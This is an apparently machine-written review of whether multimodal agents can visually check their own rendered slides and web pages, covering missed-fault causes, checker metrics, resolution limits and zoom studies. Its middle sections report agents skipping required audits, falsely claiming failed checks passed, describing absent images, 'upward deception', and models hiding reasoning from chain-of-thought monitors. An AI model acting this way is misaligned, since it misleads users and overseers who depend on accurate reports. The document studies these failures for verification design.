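# Can multimodal agents verify the fine visual details of their own outputs?

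## What a visual self-check involves

In a visual self-check, an agent inspects the rendered form of its own output to find and fix faults. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. It writes code, runs it, reads the output and picks its next action. Agents make slides, web pages, app screens and charts this way, and they are often told to look at the result before finishing.

Agents need the check because the code does not show the render, the picture that the audience sees when a file or program is displayed. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) call this a state mismatch in *DeepPresenter*, a system that generates slide decks: the agent works on HTML while users see only the finished slide, so broken images, overflowing text and low contrast come to light only after rendering. An agent therefore can't rely on rereading its code to catch these defects.

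### One slide through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent for a slide on last year's revenue. The agent plans a long title, a bar chart with one bar for each of four regions and a number above each bar, a dashed line for the sales target, and a source note in 10-point type at the bottom.

Anthropic's *PPTX*, a set of instructions given to its Claude models for making PowerPoint files, has the agent begin by writing a script that places every element by its coordinates on a canvas of 10 by 5.625 inches. If a coordinate is past the edge, the script raises no error, but the shape doesn't appear on the slide.

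Next the agent renders the file and captures an image. Following the same instructions, the agent converts the deck to PDF with LibreOffice, a free office program, and then turns each page into a JPEG at 150 dots per inch, so each slide is about 1500 by 844 pixels. For a web page, a screenshot tool opens the page in a browser and saves an image of it. OpenAI's *Build responsive front-end designs*, a guide for the coding agent Codex, uses Playwright, which controls a real browser and can resize the window to test phone and desktop layouts.

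The check can fail at rendering, before any model looks at the image, because no later step can find a fault that the image doesn't show. LibreOffice replaces fonts it lacks, and some replacements have different widths, so text that fits in the image may overflow on the real slide. Old images also stay on the disk after an edit, so Anthropic has the agent delete them and regenerate the PDF every time.

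The picture then goes to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Often it is the same model that wrote the script. A VLM divides the image into small patches and converts each one into a visual token, the unit that its language model processes. Anthropic's documentation describes patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so the slide becomes 54 columns by 31 rows, or 1,674 visual tokens. With the 32-pixel patches in OpenAI's image guide, it becomes 1,269 tokens. The 10-point source note is about 21 pixels high, so one patch holds two or three of its letters. Both companies also shrink many images that exceed a model's limits. At the "low" detail setting, GPT-6 Astra receives the slide at 512 by 288 pixels, which makes the note about 7 pixels high.

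The model then has to search the image, usually with no hint of what is wrong or where, and judge what it finds. Anthropic's slide instructions list what to look for, starting with text that overflows or runs off an edge. They also specify gaps of at least 0.3 inches and margins of at least half an inch. These are 45 and 75 pixels in the JPEG, and the model must estimate them by eye. In *FigmaEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design user interfaces, professional designers reviewed the agents' work and flagged images that covered text, long content squeezed into one screen, badly scaled pictures that left large empty areas, and progress bars that didn't match their own values. A checker can spot the covered text from the image alone, but to catch the progress bar error it has to compare the image with the data.

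Finally, the agent repairs the code and repeats the process. According to Anthropic's training material, two or three rounds are normal. Repairing faults looks easier than finding them, at least when the code makes the right answer clear. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of phone screens with planted faults, gave a fixer model the code and screenshots of 85 pages, each with one element that broke the page's style, and of 40 clean pages. Told only to correct whatever did not match, the fixer repaired 95% of the faults but also altered 12% of the clean pages. When given the true fault, it again repaired 95% and altered no clean pages. When the hints came from another model, Gemini 4 Argon, and the fixer was told to change nothing else, it repaired only 55% and altered 15% of the clean pages. Wrong findings thus draw the fixer away from real faults and spoil pages that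 were fine.

Large rewrites make repair harder because they can introduce several faults at once, making it impossible to tell which change caused which. *ReDeck* (Tian, Zeng et al., 2026), another slide system, therefore has the agent make one edit at a time and gives it a text report after each, listing the positions of elements and any overlaps or overflows the renderer has measured. This inner loop leaves out screenshots because including them at every step often led the agent to describe things that were not there. A separate critic looks at the rendered images once per round.

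Other systems also combine visual checks with checks that need less compute. *Editable Visual Design* (2026) describes a workflow that runs layout rules in a headless browser, sends a screenshot to a VLM and patches the code. *SeaSlides* (Fang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that checks for build errors, then runs scripted checks, and looks at the slides only when both pass. Removing the visual stage lowered the average score, on a five-point scale, from 4.05 to 3.90 in one version of the system and from 4.06 to 3.95 in the other. Removing the build diagnostics lowered it much more, to 3.68 and 2.54. When Zheng and colleagues removed their agent's tool for viewing renders, its average score fell from 4.44 to 4.32 with Gemini 3 Pro and from 4.19 to 3.82 with a small model trained for the task. These averages are coarse measures of visual checking because they include things it hardly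 affects, such as the readability of the source code in one study and the slide count in the other. A clipped label may not change them at all.

### Six causes of a missed fault

Any of six causes can lead an agent to declare a faulty slide finished, and a fix for one may not help with another.

*Failure to look* is a miss that occurs because the agent never loaded an image of its output into its context, though it could have. Suppose the revenue slide's title wraps onto a second line and overlaps the chart. An image of the slide would show the overlap, but the agent only reread its script. Such omissions are common. In *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build web apps from designs, 73.0% of runs lacked the page-by-page audit that the instructions required. An agent that opens an image from before its last edit has also failed to look, because it hasn't seen the current slide.

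In a *capture loss*, the agent looks at its output, but cropping or shrinking has removed the fault from the image before it reaches the model. For example, the source note overlaps the region names under the chart, but the agent checks the deck on a sheet of thumbnails, where the overlap is just a grey smear. Enlarging the thumbnail can't restore the lost detail, so the agent needs a new capture. Anthropic's instructions accordingly limit thumbnails to choosing layouts.

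In a *search failure*, the model misses a fault but can see it once told where to look, without any enlargement. For example, the model reports no faults in the chart even though the dashed target line runs through the number above the South's bar, but it answers correctly from the same image when asked whether a line crosses that number. Sun and colleagues saw signs of this gap. Frontier models could name the defect in 41 to 59 of 70 screenshots when a red box marked it, but they overlooked many faults on unmarked pages. This comparison is imperfect because the red box also reveals that something is wrong.

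When a miss comes from *too coarse a view*, the model catches the error once the region is enlarged. For example, the font lacks one symbol in the source note, so the render shows a small empty rectangle in its place. The rectangle looks like a letter at 21 pixels but not at four times that size. OpenAI's guide recommends enlarging small text for this reason. An enlarged crop also shows the model where to look, so the miss can be blamed on coarseness only if the model has already missed the error when pointed to the same spot without enlargement.

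*Failure to use the evidence* is a miss in which the model can read the detail but relies instead on what it already believed or wrote. For example, the data list 4.2 million for the North, but the chart's number format drops the decimals, so the slide shows 4. The agent reports that every label matches the data. A fresh instance of the same model, given the picture but not the script, reads the label as 4.

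The remaining kind of miss is a *perceptual limit*, which persists even when the model gets the right region, enlarged, with a direct question and no misleading context. For example, the East fell just short of its target, but its bar ends exactly on the dashed target line. The model still answers wrongly when it is shown a large crop and asked whether the bar touches the line. OpenAI lists precise spatial localization and exact counting among its models' weak points, but doesn't say in its guide how many such errors would persist after enlargement. More looking won't fix a perceptual limit, but a geometry check may. This is a program that reads the positions and sizes of elements from the page's own structure.

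### Measuring a checker

The checker may be the agent itself or a reviewer, which is a separate model instance with a fresh context. Its recall is the share of real faults it finds, and its precision is the share of its fault reports that are correct. Its false-alarm rate is the share of faultless pages on which it reports a fault. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

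In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 pages have one fault each, and the checker has a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

| | Faulty pages | Faultless pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the page | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Checker passes the page | 10 | 64 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The checker flags 26 pages, 16 of them wrongly, so its precision is 38% and its F1 is 0.43. Of the 74 pages it passes, 10 (13.5%) are still faulty, compared with 20% with no check.

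The result also depends on how many of the pages are faulty. If 50 of the 100 pages were faulty, the same checker would pass 65, and 25 of those (38%) would have a fault. For a given checker, a pass verdict multiplies the odds of a fault (the ratio of faulty to faultless pages) by a constant factor of (1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate), here 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. A checker with a higher recall of 80% would have a factor of 1 if it also raised false alarms on 80% of faultless pages, so its pass verdicts would be worthless.

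F1 can hide false alarms. Sun and colleagues note that on a set of 600 Android screenshots, half of them faulty, a checker that flags every screen scores 0.67, even though it never passes a correct one. Studies also define a hit differently. In the main *ScreenProof* tests, a finding counts only if the box the model draws matches the faulty element closely enough, which is stricter than requiring the model to notice that something on the page is wrong.

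### When to trust a pass

A pass verdict can be trusted when it lowers the chance of a fault enough for the intended use. A remaining risk of 13.5% per slide may be acceptable for a draft that a colleague will review, but it is too high for a 20-slide deck that goes straight to a client. If faults are independent, the chance that all 20 passed slides are sound is about 5%, compared with 1% for unchecked slides. False alarms also matter, because each one takes up a reviewer's time or leads to a needless edit. For a first filter ahead of a human designer, Sun and colleagues allow false alarms on at most 15% of clean pages, and none of the frontier models they tested met that limit.

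Much of the evidence on these rates comes from models that judge pages they did not make. In *ScreenProof*, the judge receives only a screenshot. An agent that checks its own slide also has the request, the script and a record of its choices. This context can help it detect, for example, that a chart is missing one of its four numbers. But it can also hurt, because after long work on the code "you tend to see what you expect rather than what rendered", according to Anthropic's slide instructions.

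Zheng and colleagues compared their slide agent's checks of its own work with those of an independent critic on the same 300 runs, using Gemini 3 Pro for both. The agent reported 212 layout defects and 43 rendering defects, such as blank slides. The critic, working in a separate context, reported 308 layout defects and 101 rendering defects. Some of the additional reports may be false alarms. According to Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. But the critic's remarks were useful for training. A small model gained 0.20 points on the five-point scale when trained on runs that included them, compared with 0.12 when trained on runs that did not.

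If a model cannot make out a detail on someone else's page, even when the detail is enlarged and the question is direct, there is little reason to expect that it can on its own page. Recall figures from other people's pages are harder to apply to self-checks. An agent with the script in its context may have higher recall for missing elements and lower recall for text it remembers writing, so anyone who applies such a figure has to argue why it should hold.

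## Whether agents look at what they made

Recall and false-alarm rates measure how well a checker judges an image it already has. An agent working on its own page has to load an image first, and usually nothing forces it to. The most detailed evidence on what agents open and skip comes from *VISTA*, the benchmark in which coding agents build apps from designs.

### Opening the design and viewing the result

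The benchmark covers ten web and eight Android applications, with 126 web pages and 576 phone screens. For each page, the agent receives a picture of the design, a structure file with the position and size of every element, and a written description. It must build a working application with a backend and a database, with no user to answer questions. Each of the 14 systems pairs a model with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. OpenAI's Codex ran five of the models, Anthropic's Claude Code ran three, and the code editor Cursor ran three. Every system attempted each task three times.

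A program then opens the finished application, finds the controls that human annotators marked in the design, and operates them. Each control gets a score from 0 to 1 for its placement and another for its behaviour, and the joint score is the average product of the two. The best joint scores were 0.553 on the web, from Grok 4.6, and 0.378 on Android, from GPT-6 Astra. On the web, 13 of the 14 systems scored lower on behaviour than on placement.

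The web instructions tell the agent to read all three inputs before writing a page and to audit the page afterwards. Many runs skipped both steps. The table lists the shares *VISTA* reports and what each is relevant to.

| What happened in the run | Share of runs | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened no design screenshot | 44.5% | Knowledge of the target |
| Agent read no structure file | 20.9% | Knowledge of the target |
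| No page-by-page audit | 73.0% | Comparison of the code with the design |
| Incomplete verification | 27.2% | Testing of the finished work |
| A check failed and the agent claimed a pass | 8.3% | Accuracy of the final report |

In Codex, agents opened no design screenshots in 71.1% of runs, compared with 21.8% in Claude Code and Cursor. They could have opened them, because Codex accepts images. The gap may come from the models as much as from the harness, because Codex ran only OpenAI's models and Claude Code only Anthropic's. Agents do follow some instructions. In a side study with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they used the prescribed web framework in 88.3% of runs.

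None of these figures measures how often an agent viewed its own page. The 44.5% concerns pictures that came with the task, and an agent could view those without viewing its own page, or the reverse. The 73.0% comes closer because the audit happens after the agent writes a page, but the audit doesn't require rendering that page. The agent is told to reread the description, walk through the structure file, reopen the design picture and search the code for every named element. An agent that did all of this would notice a missing star rating, but not a title that wraps onto a chart. The final checklist requires server responses and a login test, which an agent can do from the command line without seeing a page.

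The 73.0% is therefore indirect evidence that agents fail to look. Agents often skip a check even when the instructions spell out its steps, so it's doubtful that they look reliably without such instructions. But opening the design and checking the result may be separate habits. Codex agents opened the design least, yet they went straight from an edit to a verification step 37.2% of the time, compared with 9.5% in Claude Code and 7.5% in Cursor. Those steps include tests of every kind, so they don't show that the agents looked at a page.

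It is also unclear how much the design screenshots help. *VISTA* gave GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 the written description alone, then added the screenshots, then the structure files. Tool calls per run rose from 53.5 to 69.3 and then 71.5. Adding the screenshots raised the joint score by only 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.092 to +0.107, so the true effect could be a gain or a loss. The agents also often left the screenshots unopened. The score is based on whether controls are in the right place and work, so a clipped label or a badly spaced heading might not affect it.

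### Descriptions of missing images

Agents often end a task by saying how the output looks, for example that the title fits on one line and the bars are evenly spaced. Such a description doesn't prove that the model had an image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on questions about images without supplying the images.

The Phantom-0 test set has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays to newspapers, licence plates and floor plans. The models received each question as plain text, with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether the response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage, a confident description of an image that doesn't exist. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced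 mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence evidently didn't help them notice the missing image, since most models then produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time.

Some of the invented details are the kind a visual self-check has to get right. Gemini 3 Pro invented a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and a crowd count of exactly ninety-eight. Asked about the same non-existent tissue sample, GPT-5 identified it as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as heart muscle.

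Mirages are harder to detect because many of the answers are right. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without them. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without. These ratios include lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no benchmark, random guessing gets about 50%, so a model that scores 70% with images would keep about 71% of its accuracy by luck alone. But luck isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess.

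The reasoning a model gives with its answer doesn't prove that it looked at the image either. The researchers trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the frontier models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were comparable to those of models that were given the X-rays, and in some cases indistinguishable from them.

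Agents are exposed to this problem because their images pass through several tools, and any of them can lose an image. For example, a screenshot tool may save the file and return only its path. Models noticed missing images more often in chat apps than when programs called them directly, but a line stating that the message had one attachment seemed to cancel this advantage. A tool message such as "screenshot saved" might have the same effect. An agent checking its own slide also has far more information than the models in Phantom-0 had, because its script contains every title, colour and coordinate. It could describe the slide as planned and be mostly correct, but it would miss the places where the render differs from the plan, which the check is meant to find.

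### Images that arrive but go unused

Models may also ignore images that do reach them. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer without it. They also reworded each question four times and collected pairs of responses that had the same image but different labels. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the activations.

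On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, a linear probe predicted the label correctly 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy on two other benchmarks was between 57% and 68%. A classifier that used only the wording of the responses reached 62% and 59% on VQA-RAD, so the activations carry some information that the wording doesn't. The probe's accuracy on VQA-RAD rose to 97% and 96% when it used the difference between the activations with and without the image, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the labels were made by comparing the same two runs.

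Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages arise either when the model answers from the text and disregards the image, or when it forms an internal representation of a false image and answers from that. To separate the two, they measured how much the question alone helps the model, as log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?"). For Ovis, this averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. On average, the radiology questions did not help the model reach the right answer, yet they still produced mirages, which fits the false-image explanation.

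This account is still a hypothesis. The researchers didn't alter the activations to see whether the behaviour would change. Their labels are also rough, since a model that guesses correctly without the image and then reads the image correctly is still labelled "mirage-like". The method needs access to the activations, so it is of little use to someone running an agent on a commercial model.

### Tool calls that add nothing

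A tool call can run without giving the model anything new, although it looks like firmer evidence than a description because the harness records it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a street-food photo. Before answering, it wrote and ran a Python snippet that only reloaded and displayed the original photo, without cropping or enlarging it. A model without tools answered correctly on its first attempt.

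The study examines two open-source agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to manipulate images and do calculations. The researchers compared each agent with two alternatives that had no tools: the same agent under a prompt that forbade code, and a separately trained model that receives the image but reasons only in text. On 15 benchmarks of photographs, text reading, charts and mathematics, at least one alternative also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme did.

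Guo and colleagues then compared each agent's answers to questions on which it had called a tool with its answers to the same questions without tools.

| Outcome | Without tools | With tools | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved success | Right | Right | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Unrepaired failure | Wrong | Wrong | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Correction | Wrong | Right | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Induced error | Right | Wrong | 9.4% | 4.0% |

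The tools corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. In text reading, which matters most for labels and footnotes, they spoiled slightly more than they corrected. DeepEyesV2 corrected 3.7% of its answers and spoiled 6.2%, while Thyme corrected 0.5% and spoiled 2.7%. Thyme's tools did help in mathematics, correcting 22.0% of answers and spoiling 3.3%, but it called them on only 123 of those questions. Some of the corrections and errors are probably noise, since a model can answer the same question differently on two runs.

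The researchers also had another model label whether each tool call's output was new, whether it was reliable, and whether the agent used it properly. They checked 40% of the labels by hand. In text reading, 63.6% of DeepEyesV2's calls merely confirmed what it had already concluded. With photographs, 63.7% failed or contributed nothing. Some calls supplied new, correct information that the agent used, but DeepEyesV2 had already solved 59.7% of the questions in those cases without tools, and Thyme had solved 79.4%.

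In another test, the researchers kept the tool calls but replaced every result with an empty placeholder. On questions about photographs, the correctness of DeepEyesV2's answers matched its usual runs 90.0% of the time. When it received the results without the calls, the match fell to 82.8%, about the same as with no tools. The calls alone therefore preserved its behaviour better than the results alone. Thyme matched its usual runs on about 99% of the photograph questions in both conditions.

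These findings apply only partly to a visual self-check. In all of the tests, the model had the image from the start, whereas an agent that takes its first screenshot of a slide is seeing the slide for the first time. The results apply better to repeated looks, such as reopening the same screenshot or cropping a region. Frontier agents may also use their tools better than DeepEyesV2, which builds on a 7-billion-parameter model.

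Agents may call tools frequently because of how they were trained. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Act Wisely* that open-source agents often call tools on more than 80 or 90% of questions. They trained a model called Metis with a reward of 1/(T + 1) for a correct answer that took T calls, and no such reward for a wrong answer. Metis called tools on about 2% of questions, compared with 98% under standard training, and was more accurate. The number of screenshots or crops in a log is therefore a poor measure of how carefully an agent checked its work.

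### False claims of having checked

An agent's final report can also be wrong about which checks it ran and how they ended. In the 8.3% of *VISTA* runs with a false pass, a check failed and the agent claimed success anyway. In one of these runs, an agent was building a job board, and its test script was set to stop at the first error, which came when wget, a download program, wasn't available. The agent still reported in its closing message that the login and page checks had succeeded. The 8.3% would not include an agent that claimed a check it had never started, so the share of runs with some false claim may be higher.

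Such a message need not be a deliberate lie, since an agent that overlooks the script's output could write the same thing. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader pattern called agentic upward deception, in which an agent runs into an obstacle, conceals its failure and does things the user didn't request, without reporting them. An agent would fit this description if its screenshot tool failed and it wrote up the visual check from its code instead.

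The companies' own tests suggest that newer models make fewer false claims. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's review of Anthropic's June system card (2026), reports dishonesty rates in coding summaries of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *VISTA* included both models, but its 8.3% is an average over all its systems and may hide a similar spread. Coding summaries cover much more than visual checks, so the coding-summary rates don't show how often a model falsely claims to have looked at a page.

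Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. Hallucinating inputs would include describing a screenshot that never arrived. But Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt asks it to assert something it knows is false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. If a report template has a fixed line confirming that the agent inspected every slide, the agent might therefore fill in the line without having inspected them.

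OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so their number is only weak evidence of whether agents made the checks they claim.

Reading a model's reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch false claims. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Anthropic likewise ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its thinking. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that agents hide skipped checks in ordinary work. It is still a reason to rely on the harness's records rather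 than on what the model writes.

### What a log must hold

To show that an agent looked at the revenue slide, a log has to record the image that entered the model's context, not just a file path or a message that the tool saved a screenshot. Under the Android instructions in *VISTA*, listing a file or reading its bytes likewise doesn't count as opening the image. The harness should therefore save each image exactly as the model received it. Token counts provide a second check. The slide takes up 1,674 visual tokens with Anthropic's 28-pixel patches, so if the input grew by only 50 tokens after the screenshot call, the model didn't receive the slide at that size.

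The log must also show whether the image matches the current version of the slide. It can store a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for the deck at each edit and each render. If the agent moved the source note after its last screenshot, the hashes differ and that screenshot no longer counts as a check. For a 20-slide deck, the log also needs the slide number and pixel size of every image, because one sheet of thumbnails includes every slide but makes the source note too small to read.

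The log needs to include the raw output and exit codes of scripted checks next to the agent's summary. On the job board, an exit code would have shown at once that the test script had stopped early. The agent should also name the image each finding refers to, so a reviewer can open it and check the claim.

With such records, anyone can directly compute how often agents fail to look at their work, as the share of finished pages whose last version never reached the model as an image. The records can't show that the agent's verdict depended on the image, because a model may receive an image and still answer from its script. Testing that requires a control run without the image.

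## What is lost between the rendered page and the model

Even when a log proves that a screenshot reached the model, the screenshot may no longer contain the detail the agent was supposed to check. Detail can disappear when a tool captures the page, when a service shrinks the capture, or when the model converts it into visual tokens.

### From page to visual tokens

A browser tool usually captures only the visible part of the page, unless the agent asks for the full page. The service that runs the model then shrinks the capture if it exceeds the pixel budget, the largest number of pixels the model accepts per image. After that, the model's vision encoder turns the image into visual tokens.

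Suppose an agent captures a web page at 2,560 by 1,440 pixels, with capital letters 12 pixels high. If the service limits images to 0.2 megapixels, it shrinks the capture to about 596 by 335 pixels, which has 18.4 times fewer pixels in total. Each side is √18.4 ≈ 4.3 times shorter, so the letters are now about 3 pixels high. With patches of 28 by 28 pixels, the page gets about 255 tokens instead of 4,700. Each token now covers roughly five lines of text, with about a dozen letters from each, instead of about three letters from a single line.

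### Current image limits

Most current settings allow more than this. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to sending images to Claude, models from Claude 4.7 onwards accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 visual tokens. The example page just fits, because its 92 columns and 52 rows of patches take exactly 4,784 tokens. Other Claude models are limited to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. OpenAI leaves images for GPT-6 Astra at full size by default but rejects any that need more than 30,000 patches.

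Google's *Media resolution* gives the limits for Gemini 3 and 4 only in tokens: 280, 560, 1,120 (the default) or 2,240 per image. It doesn't state how many pixels a token covers. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, estimated that number from the smallest text that Gemini 3.8 Flash could read in images of different sizes. The Gemini rows below use their estimates.

| Model and setting | Limit per image | Size of the example page on arrival | Height of a 12-pixel letter |
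|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 px and 4,784 tokens | 2,560 × 1,440 | 12 px |
| Other Claude models | 1,568 px and 1,568 tokens | 1,456 × 819 | 7 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | Rejected above 30,000 patches | 2,560 × 1,440 | 12 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 2,500 patches | about 2,105 × 1,184 | 10 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 512 px | 512 × 288 | 2 px |
| Gemini, default | 1,120 tokens | at least 2,300 px wide | 11 to 12 px |
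| Gemini, "low" | 280 tokens | about 1,300 px wide | 6 px |

Tall captures lose more detail. If the agent captures a full page of 1,440 by 6,000 pixels, Claude's long-side limit reduces it to about 618 pixels wide, and 12-pixel letters become 5 pixels high. GPT-6 Astra's default setting would leave the same capture at full size.

Claude normally shrinks oversized images without warning. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* describes an option that returns an error instead, which is a sensible choice for a visual self-check. Oversized screenshots from Anthropic's computer-use tools always trigger an error. Requests with more than 20 images have a stricter size limit, and images from earlier turns count towards the 20, so an agent that checks a 20-slide deck twice will exceed that number. Anthropic advises keeping both sides of every image within 3,000 pixels in such requests.

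Gemini uses 560 tokens for each page of a PDF by default, half as many as for an image. At the "low", "medium" and "high" settings it also receives the PDF's embedded text, so it might read a label in full even though the label is cut off on the page. An agent that checks for clipped text should send the page as an image.

### How small readable text can be

Vohra and Xu tested seven models with an eye exam. Each image showed a random five-character code on a white label, with a red ring around it so that the model didn't have to search. The capital letters ranged from 4 to 128 pixels in height, and the images from 1,024 by 768 to 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. They defined a model's readable size as the letter height at which it read half the codes correctly.

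In the smallest images, every model's readable size was 6 pixels or less. Between the smallest and largest images, it rose from 4.2 to 12.0 pixels for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 4.2 to 13.2 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its default resolution. For Claude, shrinking explains most of the rise. The newer limits keep 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older ones, so if only shrinking mattered, the readable size would be 1.74 times larger under the older limits. The measured ratio in the largest images was 1.73 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5, although it was about 1.55 in the next size down. Shrinking isn't the only cause for every model, because the readable size of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across three image sizes that its host didn't shrink.

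*Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) found a similar threshold using computer-made eye charts. Most of the commercial models tested read at least 90% of characters at about 5 pixels. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra read only 27%, while a 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on blurry text read 48%, so the threshold depends partly on training. In video frames of real objects, accuracy began to fall at about 20 pixels. Rendered pages are closer to the clean charts, but heavy JPEG compression or a photograph behind the text could raise the threshold.

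These thresholds are too low for proofreading. A model that reads each character correctly 90% of the time would read a ten-character label without error only 35% of the time, if its errors are independent. Font size also overstates the height of the letters, because in common fonts a capital is only about 70% as high as the nominal size. The capitals in the revenue slide's 21-pixel source note are about 15 pixels high, which is comfortable at full size, but they shrink to about 5 pixels at OpenAI's "low" setting.

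### What a zoom adds

Zooming in on an image changes several things at once. It removes the surroundings, spreads the region over more visual tokens and, if the service shrank the first image, supplies pixels that the model never had. When a model misses a detail and then gets it right after a zoom, the correction therefore does not by itself show that pixels were missing before. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these effects for 2,753 failures that a zoom repaired.

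They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. The questions came from V\* (small objects in photos), ZoomBench (a mix of fine details) and TextVQA (text in photos). The researchers varied the pixel budget for the first image from full resolution down to about 17 times fewer pixels, close to the 18 times in the web page example. They took the correct region from human annotations, so the models didn't have to find it. For each failure, they kept the first image fixed and tried four kinds of second look, from cheapest to most expensive:

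- *Reuse* gives the language model the region's existing visual tokens again, without running the vision encoder.
- *Isolation* masks the background, or encodes the region separately at the same size.
- *Re-tokenization* enlarges the pixels that the model already received, so the region gets more tokens but no new information.
- *New pixels* come from a crop of the original image at higher resolution.

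The researchers paired each second look with a control they call a sham, which applies the same operation to a random region of the same size. The sham shows how often an answer changes merely because the prompt is longer or contains a second image. A second look counted as a repair only if the model gave the right answer and rated it more probable than all the alternatives combined. The researchers then assigned each failure to the look that used the least compute among those that repaired it when their shams did not.

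In one photo, Qwen2.5-VL could name the colour of a purple bag only after the researchers enlarged the pixels it already had. In another photo, it mistook a spider on a sail for a bird until it received new pixels.

At 17 times downsampling, the models corrected 47 to 73% of their failures when the pixels they had already received were enlarged, depending on the model and benchmark. With the sham, they corrected 1 to 3%. Most of these failures therefore came from too coarse a view, not from missing pixels. The table shows the minimum look needed at this budget, averaged over the models.

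| Cheapest look that repairs the failure | V\* (objects) | ZoomBench (mixed) | TextVQA (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 13% | 12% | 5% |
| Isolation | 21% | 15% | 10% |
| Re-tokenization | 42% | 32% | 36% |
| New pixels | 23% | 41% | 50% |

Judging by these tests alone, the failures in the last row are capture losses. Reuse and isolation identify the location without enlarging it, so the failures they fix resemble search failures.

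The share that needed new pixels depended mainly on how much the service shrank the image. At 4× downsampling, it was only 12% for V\* and 23% for the other two benchmarks. Each doubling of the downsampling factor multiplied the odds of needing new pixels by 1.5 to 1.6, controlling for the target's size.

They also tested how much enlargement helps. For objects, accuracy kept rising until the region was 6 to 12 times its original width and height, which takes 36 to 144 times as many tokens. For text, enlarging the pixels the model had already received stopped helping at 4 times the original width and height, after fixing 49 to 56% of the failures. Giving the model new pixels fixed about 90% at only 3 times. Even with the enlargement that worked best for each failure, 27 to 35% of the text failures still needed new pixels, compared with 6 to 17% of the failures on V\*.

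All these figures are shares of the failures that zooming in can fix, and it can't fix many others. On ZoomBench at the tightest budget, zooming into the correct region raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 33.5% to only 47.0%.

### When to enlarge and when to capture again

An agent can use the size of the capture and the limits above to calculate how tall the letters are in the image the model receives. If capitals are at least 6 pixels tall, their shapes have probably survived, and enlarging a crop two to four times may make them easier to read. If they are 3 pixels tall, as in the 0.2-megapixel example, they are blurred, and enlarging the crop doesn't restore the lost detail.

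The remedy depends on where the pixels were lost. If the service shrank a sharp screenshot, the agent can crop the region from the original file, which is still on disk. If the capture itself was small, such as a sheet of thumbnails, the agent has to render the page again at a higher pixel density. For a web page, it should keep the window width the same, because a wider window can change the layout and hide the fault.

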